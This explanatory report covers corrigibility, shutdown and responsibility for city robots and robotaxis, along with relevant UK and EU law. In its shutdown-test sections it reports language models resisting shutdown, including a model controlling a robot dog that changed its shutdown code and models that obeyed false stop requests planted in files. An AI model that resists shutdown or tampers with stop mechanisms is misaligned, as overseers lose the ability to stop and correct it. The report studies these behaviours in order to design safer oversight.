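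Learning can also weaken a robot's incentive to accept correction. A robot that starts with a confidence of 0.6 in its shortcuts may reach 0.99 after watching people approve hundreds of them, and it would then stop deferring to anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. That may be reasonable for the shortcuts it has seen, but not if it becomes equally confident about cutting through a playground on the day of a school fair.

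Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection in 2015. An agent can be unsure what satisfies people and still resist attempts to give it a goal other than satisfying them. They imagine an agent that studies whether opiates or stimulants please people more, and that resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, a delivery robot designed to learn what its customers want might defer to them about shortcuts but resist an operator who wanted it to consider pedestrians too.

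Later papers changed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would choose under any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the robot and the person have the same information. It finds that a robot may then avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. For example, a robot's laser scanner may show a clear path through smoke while the person sees only a grey image. The person would sensibly stop the robot, but if the robot cannot share its scan, it serves the person better by continuing. This result is worrying for remote supervision, where the machine and the person routinely see different things.

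The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2024 without using the game. He proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, an agent that expects a better outcome if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to keep it from being pressed. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what the agent learns when a person asks it to stop. He argues that an urgent request suggests that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about harm should then prefer to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to.

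Thorstad's reply is about requests that would prevent a catastrophe, and it seems weaker for routine corrections. "Stop, there's a child behind you" gives a robot a strong reason to stop, whatever its exact objective. An instruction to spend more time giving way to pedestrians contains no such warning, so the robot will accept it only if its objective already gives weight to the operator's wishes.

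### Interruptions during learning

A robot that learns while it works can learn to avoid correction even if it has no model of its off switch. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each trip across a busy square and 0.6 for each trip by a side street. An attendant switches it off on half of its trips across the square because of the crowds, and it gets no reward for those trips. Its average reward for crossing the square is now 0.5, so it learns to take the side street. The numbers come from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), whose own example is a warehouse robot that people carry indoors when it rains.

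The attendant wanted to deal with the crowds on particular days, not to teach the robot to avoid the square. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in what the robot does. The attendant's button forces it to take a particular action, such as turning back. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether the robot does so depends on how its learning method uses the experience of being interrupted.

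Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of how much reward to expect after each action in each situation. They differ in how they value an action that leads to a new situation $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $Q$ is the current estimate in the table. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next.

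Suppose that once the robot reaches the edge of the square, crossing is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2, while the side street is worth 7. This example ignores the discount and the penalty for getting there. The attendant makes the robot turn back half the time.

| Method | Value of going to the square | Value of the side street | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 7 | Square |
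| Sarsa | (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 | 7 | Side street |

Q-learning is already safely interruptible because a forced turn does not alter its estimate of the best action. Sarsa, however, treats the forced turn as part of the robot's own behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change. When calculating the value, the program replaces the forced action with one the robot's own policy would have picked, usually crossing.

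Their proof requires the robot to sometimes ignore the button while it is learning, because a robot that people always stopped at the square would never find out what crossing is worth. Under the slowest version of one schedule in the paper, it would ignore one press in ten after 100 visits to a place and one in 100 after 10,000. Ignoring the button is acceptable in a simulator but not in a crowded square.

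Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward is right. If the attendant stopped the robot because it kept brushing past children, the operator would want it to learn from being stopped, but a safely interruptible robot would head straight back to the square. The operator would need to add a penalty for passing too close.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open two questions that matter for city robots. They do not know whether every learning method can easily be made safely interruptible, and they mention in particular methods that adjust the policy directly, as GIGAFLOW's training did. They also do not cover scheduled shutdowns. A robot that knows it will be switched off at 2 am should first finish its delivery or park somewhere sensible, but a safely interruptible one acts as if the shutdown will not happen.

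### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiments. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction, that shutdown took priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 percent.

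Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions with no clear order of priority. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the shutdown immediately in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. With a warning that it must comply, the figure rose to 84 percent. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, and told the model how to comply, the figure rose to 100 percent, even when the researchers told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure, including looking through files before complying.

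The results are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in that model. They are weaker evidence against the incentive that Soares and colleagues described, which can arise from an unfinished task alone. One commenter on the post argued that the models had followed exactly that reasoning but gave more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter added that developers cannot write an instruction for every case in advance. Clear instructions are useful to a robot's operator under either explanation, but they fully solve the problem only if ambiguity is its whole cause.

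A larger test suggests it is not the whole cause. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a way to check whether each request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of requests, depending on the type of work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 percent on command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent.

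Some models refused a request even after confirming that it was genuine. In the recordings of real developers' conversations, about 61 percent of the failures came after such a confirmation. The stated reason was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. One model treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry. These figures may slightly exaggerate resistance, because the test offered "defer" and "reject" as permitted replies. In the same conversations, 18.5 percent of failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose "defer".

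When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 percent. They also hid false stop requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. A model that can't tell real stop requests from false ones will be either easy to sabotage or hard to stop. Traffic signals have the same problem with requests from fire engines, and proof of the sender's identity helps in both cases.

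The test records only how a model responds to a request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. It also covers only programming, where a delay of a few seconds rarely hurts anyone.

### The robot dog

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog with the task of patrolling a room. The model saw through the dog's camera and issued movement commands. The room had a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would turn the robot off at its next action.

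When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the shutdown code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this behavior less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Three cases in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the real dog may be no more obedient than the simulated one. Google DeepMind's explanation could also apply here, because orders to patrol may leave it unclear whether the button takes priority. Still, the test shows that a model can connect a person's hand on a button with its own shutdown and then act to prevent it.

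It also exposes an avoidable design mistake. The button worked through software that the model could edit, so it could stop the model only if the model left that software intact. *The Law of Stop* recommends limiting what a system can do in advance and adding outside safeguards that work without its cooperation. On a delivery robot, the button could cut power to the motors through a circuit that the language model cannot reach. The model might still steer the robot away from a person reaching for the button. A low top speed would help, because most people can catch a robot that moves at walking pace.

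## Who is responsible after priorities are changed

A machine that accepts every correction can still hurt somebody while carrying one out. When that happens, several people have influenced what it did. An engineer decided which changes the software would accept, a company allowed somebody to make them, and that person made the change the machine was carrying out.

### A cyclist hit during an evacuation

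Suppose a gas main breaks at 5:30 pm and a dispatcher sends a robotaxi company an emergency geofencing message covering eight city blocks. The company orders its twelve cars in the area to leave. One turns right across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist.

Whether the order changed how the car drove matters more than whether it brought the car to the corner where it hit the cyclist. The passenger who booked the car's last trip also helped bring it there, and nobody would blame the passenger. Investigators could replay the recorded scene in a simulator, once with the order in force and once without it. If the car hits the cyclist both times, the car's ordinary driving was at fault, and the order only affected where it was.

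Suppose instead that the car would wait for the cyclist if there were no order. The engineers may have programmed it to accept a smaller gap, say 1 metre instead of 1.5, while leaving a closed area. They could have had a decent reason, since a hesitant car can block a fire engine. But the dispatcher thought she was only restricting where the cars could go, and she unknowingly also changed how much a cyclist's safety counted. The engineers, and the managers who approved the smaller gap, are mostly responsible for that change. Contissa and colleagues similarly hold the manufacturer liable if their ethical dial offers an illegal setting.

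The company is also responsible for how it carried out the order, for instance if it sent all twelve cars down the same narrow street at rush hour. The dispatcher is responsible for the order itself. If she outlined the wrong eight blocks, she exposed the cyclist to a risk for no benefit, though the car should still have given way. The car can't pay damages or learn from a reprimand, so anyone who blames it still has to find out who chose its settings.

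| What the investigation finds | Who could most easily have prevented the crash |
|---|---|
| The car would have hit the cyclist on any trip | The engineers |
| The order made the car accept a smaller gap | The engineers and the managers who approved it |
| The company knew of the problem and kept using the routine | The company |
| The dispatcher closed the wrong streets | The dispatcher, for the needless trip, and the engineers, for the failure to give way |

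### The records that would settle it

An investigator would need at least:

- the dispatcher's message, with its time, boundary, duration and reason
- the instruction the company sent to each car, and when the car received it
- the software version, and every weight and limit in force before and after the order
- the name of whoever approved those values, and the tests they relied on
- the car's sensor data and the manoeuvres it considered
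- what the dispatcher and the company's remote staff could see, and how they had trained

The clocks also have to agree. If the company's server clock is ten seconds behind, a crash that happened five seconds before the order went out will seem to have happened five seconds after.

The company would hold most of these records, and the replay would require the company's software. A California notice of noncompliance would add little, because it identifies the violation and the car but not the order the car was following. The dispatcher's agency should at least keep its own copies of the message and the company's reply.

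### Tracking reasons and tracing people

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions that a system must meet to be under human control. They developed the conditions for weapons and then applied them to cars.

The first is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. An evacuation routine could pass its tests in the same way. If engineers tested it only at 3 am, the cars would leave promptly and hit nobody, whether or not the routine took account of cyclists. Tracking requires that the cars would have waited if a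 cyclist had been there.

The dispatcher closed the area to protect people. A car that endangers a cyclist to leave quickly follows her instruction but not her reason for giving it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction: "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails".

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with a weapon. The programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the gas leak, the engineers may know that nobody has tested the evacuation routine near cycle lanes,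 but assume that dispatchers will use it only on empty streets. The dispatcher accepts responsibility for her order but believes the cars always give way. Tracing fails in both cases because no one person both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

Somebody could have discovered this before the gas leak. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks practical. In California, an agency spends weeks arranging contacts with the company, and during that time it could ask what the cars do when told to leave.

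The account gives less guidance on whose reasons should count, which is the main dispute over any system with adjustable priorities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car should obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. On that view, a driving profile that lets the car exceed the speed limit would reduce human control over the car, even though a person chose the profile.

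Control does not guarantee good behaviour either. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot operate within the laws of war is in control of it and therefore culpable. The same is true of a company that knowingly reduces the gap its cars leave for cyclists.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes the task as closing a "control-gap", which means building systems whose risk is morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame. Making the risk acceptable is more important than assigning blame, but a person injured by such a system, such as a cyclist, will still want to know who will pay compensation.

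### Blame for the nearest person

After an accident, whoever touched the controls last is often the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by EPIC). Memex's *Moral crumple zones* links the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

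A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a job in which one person watched a car that nearly always drove itself, which made her inattention foreseeable.

Experiments suggest that the public may also be too lenient towards the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the human was supposed to take over if the machine made a mistake. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. None of the crashes involved someone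 changing a setting remotely, so the result may not apply to the dispatcher. If it does, a jury that learned she had drawn the boundary carelessly might pay too little attention to why the car failed to give way.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software that writes software, proposes holding people responsible only as far as they had the authority to stop the action, could see what was happening, and had the tools and time to intervene. This test works well for the gas leak.

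| | Dispatcher | Company's remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Over the closure, not over a car | Can stop a car |
| Information | The emergency, but not the cars' cameras | The cameras, if somebody is looking |
| Tools | A boundary and a duration | Advice, or an order to stop |
| Time once the car starts to turn | None | A second or two at best |

Nobody could realistically have stopped the turn once it began. Most of the responsibility therefore belongs to people who made decisions earlier, when they had time to think. According to the paper, if a job carries more responsibility than control, the organisation can move the responsibility to whoever already has control. It could presumably also give the person in that job better controls, but a camera feed from every robotaxi would probably not help a dispatcher who is handling a gas leak.

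The paper also recommends asking staff who they think is in charge, and treats inconsistent answers as evidence of a problem. Researchers have used the tracking and tracing conditions in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Before anyone is hurt, a city could ask its dispatchers and a robotaxi company's staff the same questions in an afternoon.

### Why people use rare overrides badly

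In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why leaving a person in charge of emergencies often works poorly. She was writing about chemical plants and aircraft, but much of her argument applies to anyone who has to correct an automated system.

Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator loses them after years of watching a machine. People also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge reports that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Somebody who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and usually has to do so because something unusual has gone wrong.

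Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so constant watching isn't a solution. Requiring people to keep a log does not fix the problem, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If a county has 60 dispatchers who send 12 geofencing messages a year between them, each will send one about every five years, which is too rarely to become good at it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

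Some overrides, such as pressing a stop button, need very little skill, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. Changing a priority is harder because the person has to predict what the machine will do next. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she advises teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. A drill for dispatchers could include a case in which closing the area would send the cars past a school as it lets out, so the right decision is to close fewer streets.

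Her argument also limits what it means to approve a new weight. A computer compares too many options, too quickly, for anyone to check, so a person can judge only whether the results look acceptable, such as whether pedestrians are waiting less. An engineer who approves a new bus priority should therefore be responsible for checking the results over the following weeks, rather than for every green light.

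### Britain's division of duties

The United Kingdom has tried to settle some of these questions before a crash happens. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in a self-driving vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is on. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA, this person can in certain circumstances claim immunity for offences arising from how the vehicle drives. The company that obtained the vehicle's authorisation, such as the manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead.

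CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that a robotaxi carrying only passengers, or nobody, needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

This protects the person in the driving seat from being blamed for a failure they had little control over. In the gas leak, the authorised company would be responsible for the unsafe turn, and the licensed operator for how it handled the order. The dispatcher is not one of the three parties, so ordinary negligence law would presumably apply to her.

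Compensation can be handled separately. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a qualifying self-driving vehicle pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the cyclist would not have to wait for investigators to reconstruct the weights before being compensated.

The British system would also make it hard to offer a "Mad Max" profile in a self-driving car. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes self-driving systems as ones that can drive safely and legally without human monitoring, while driver-assistance systems always need a driver in charge. A system with a setting that breaks the speed limit would be unlikely to count as self-driving. From 7 January 2027, companies will face restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving.

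Much of the Act had no legal force by December 2026. The official online edition of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 11 June, labels Part 2, which contains the user-in-charge's immunity, "prospective", meaning not yet in force. An encyclopedia article, also called *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, says the government has delayed full operation until late 2027. The permit scheme for automated passenger services did start on 15 May 2026, but without its civil penalties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

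### Europe's rule for overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or stop it, understand its abilities and limits, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. This makes it harder to blame an overseer who never had a real chance to intervene, because whoever failed to provide that chance has also broken a duty. But a company could meet the requirement on paper with a long manual and a stop button, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that these would help little in an emergency.

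Article 14 does not apply yet either. The EU postponed it in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include some traffic management. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

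Robotaxis are mostly outside the Act because the EU regulates motor vehicles separately, though vehicle law is supposed to adopt similar requirements eventually. The July amendment moved machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, into the same category.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a traffic signal system as high-risk if it monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly, or if it puts some road users ahead of others, as bus priority does. This applies only if the government has formally identified the road authority or other operator as critical. The draft does not require anyone to tell the supplier which operators those are, so residents may not be able to find out whether Article 14 protects them.

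An assessor should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. In Pittsburgh, Surtrac chooses the green times, but an ordinary controller still prevents crossing traffic from getting a green light at the same time. If Surtrac ran in a European city, its supplier could argue that a failure would cause long waits but not collisions. The amended Act strengthens that argument because its definition of a safety function excludes software meant solely to optimise performance. The supplier would still have to show that a failure could not endanger anyone, even by causing a jam that traps an ambulance.

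Software that only analyses traffic, without directly triggering changes, is outside the high-risk category. This could tempt a city to have an employee click "accept" on every new timing plan, which would avoid the rules and give the city someone to blame. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) discourages this by telling assessors to judge a divided system as a whole. But the guidelines are not binding, and no final version seems to have followed.

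### Approving a range of settings

A regulator approves a system based on tests run with particular settings. If somebody later doubles the weight on speed, the old results may no longer describe how the system behaves on the street. Requiring a new approval for every change would keep the evidence valid, but then nobody could change a priority while the system was running.

The alternative is to approve a range of settings in advance. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 makes this possible, since a change that the maker foresaw and covered in its original assessment does not count as a "substantial modification". A city could then change the weight given to buses without a new assessment, as long as it stayed within the tested range.

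Testing a range can be extremely expensive. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a car crashes no more often than American drivers, who average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. If the true crash rate is $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $n$ kilometres without a crash is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For a car exactly as safe as the average driver, that chance falls to 5 percent when

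$$n \approx \frac{3}{\lambda} \approx 2.5 \text{ million km}$$

A car that covers this distance without a crash is probably at least as safe as the average driver. Waymo's fleet drives that far in under three days. But if the car has six adjustable settings with five positions each, there are $5^6$ = 15,625 combinations. Testing each one over this distance would take the same fleet about 116 years.

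| What the regulator approves | Combinations | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed configuration | 1 | Under 3 days |
| Five presets | 5 | About 2 weeks |
| Six settings with five positions each | 15,625 | About 116 years |

Simulation makes it affordable to test the largest range. Apple's researchers estimated that GIGAFLOW costs $5 per million kilometres, and at that rate all 15,625 combinations would cost about $200,000. But the results would be only as good as the simulator, and GIGAFLOW does not test whether a car can recognise a cyclist through a wet camera. A manufacturer could use simulation to find the worst combinations and then test those on real roads.

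Testing only the extremes would take even fewer tests, but the settings between them may not be safe. Learned systems can change their behaviour abruptly, as when a slightly lower penalty makes a car start running red lights. A combination in the middle of the range may also be worse than either end. A fast car that keeps long gaps and a slow car that keeps short ones might both be safe, while a moderately fast car with moderately short gaps might hit somebody. Switching between settings also needs its own tests. Five presets allow 20 different switches, and any of them could happen halfway through a turn.

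For most city systems, a few presets seem better than continuous dials. People can understand presets, regulators can test them, and an investigator can tell immediately which one was active. However, some people will want a setting that is not on the list. For instance, a city with an unusually large number of elderly pedestrians might have to wait months for approval of a longer crossing time.

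A fixed safety check can make a wider range of weights acceptable. If a separate program always keeps the car 1.5 metres from a cyclist, the evidence for that program remains largely valid when the other weights change. In the gas leak, such a check would have prevented the evacuation routine from reducing that distance, whatever the dispatcher ordered.

Sooner or later an emergency will require a setting that nobody has tested. The safest response is usually to switch to a fallback state that has passed its tests, or to close the area and wait. If an official decides that neither will work, the approval could allow an untested setting for a few hours, provided that the official can monitor the system and stop it. The log should record the official's name before the change takes effect.
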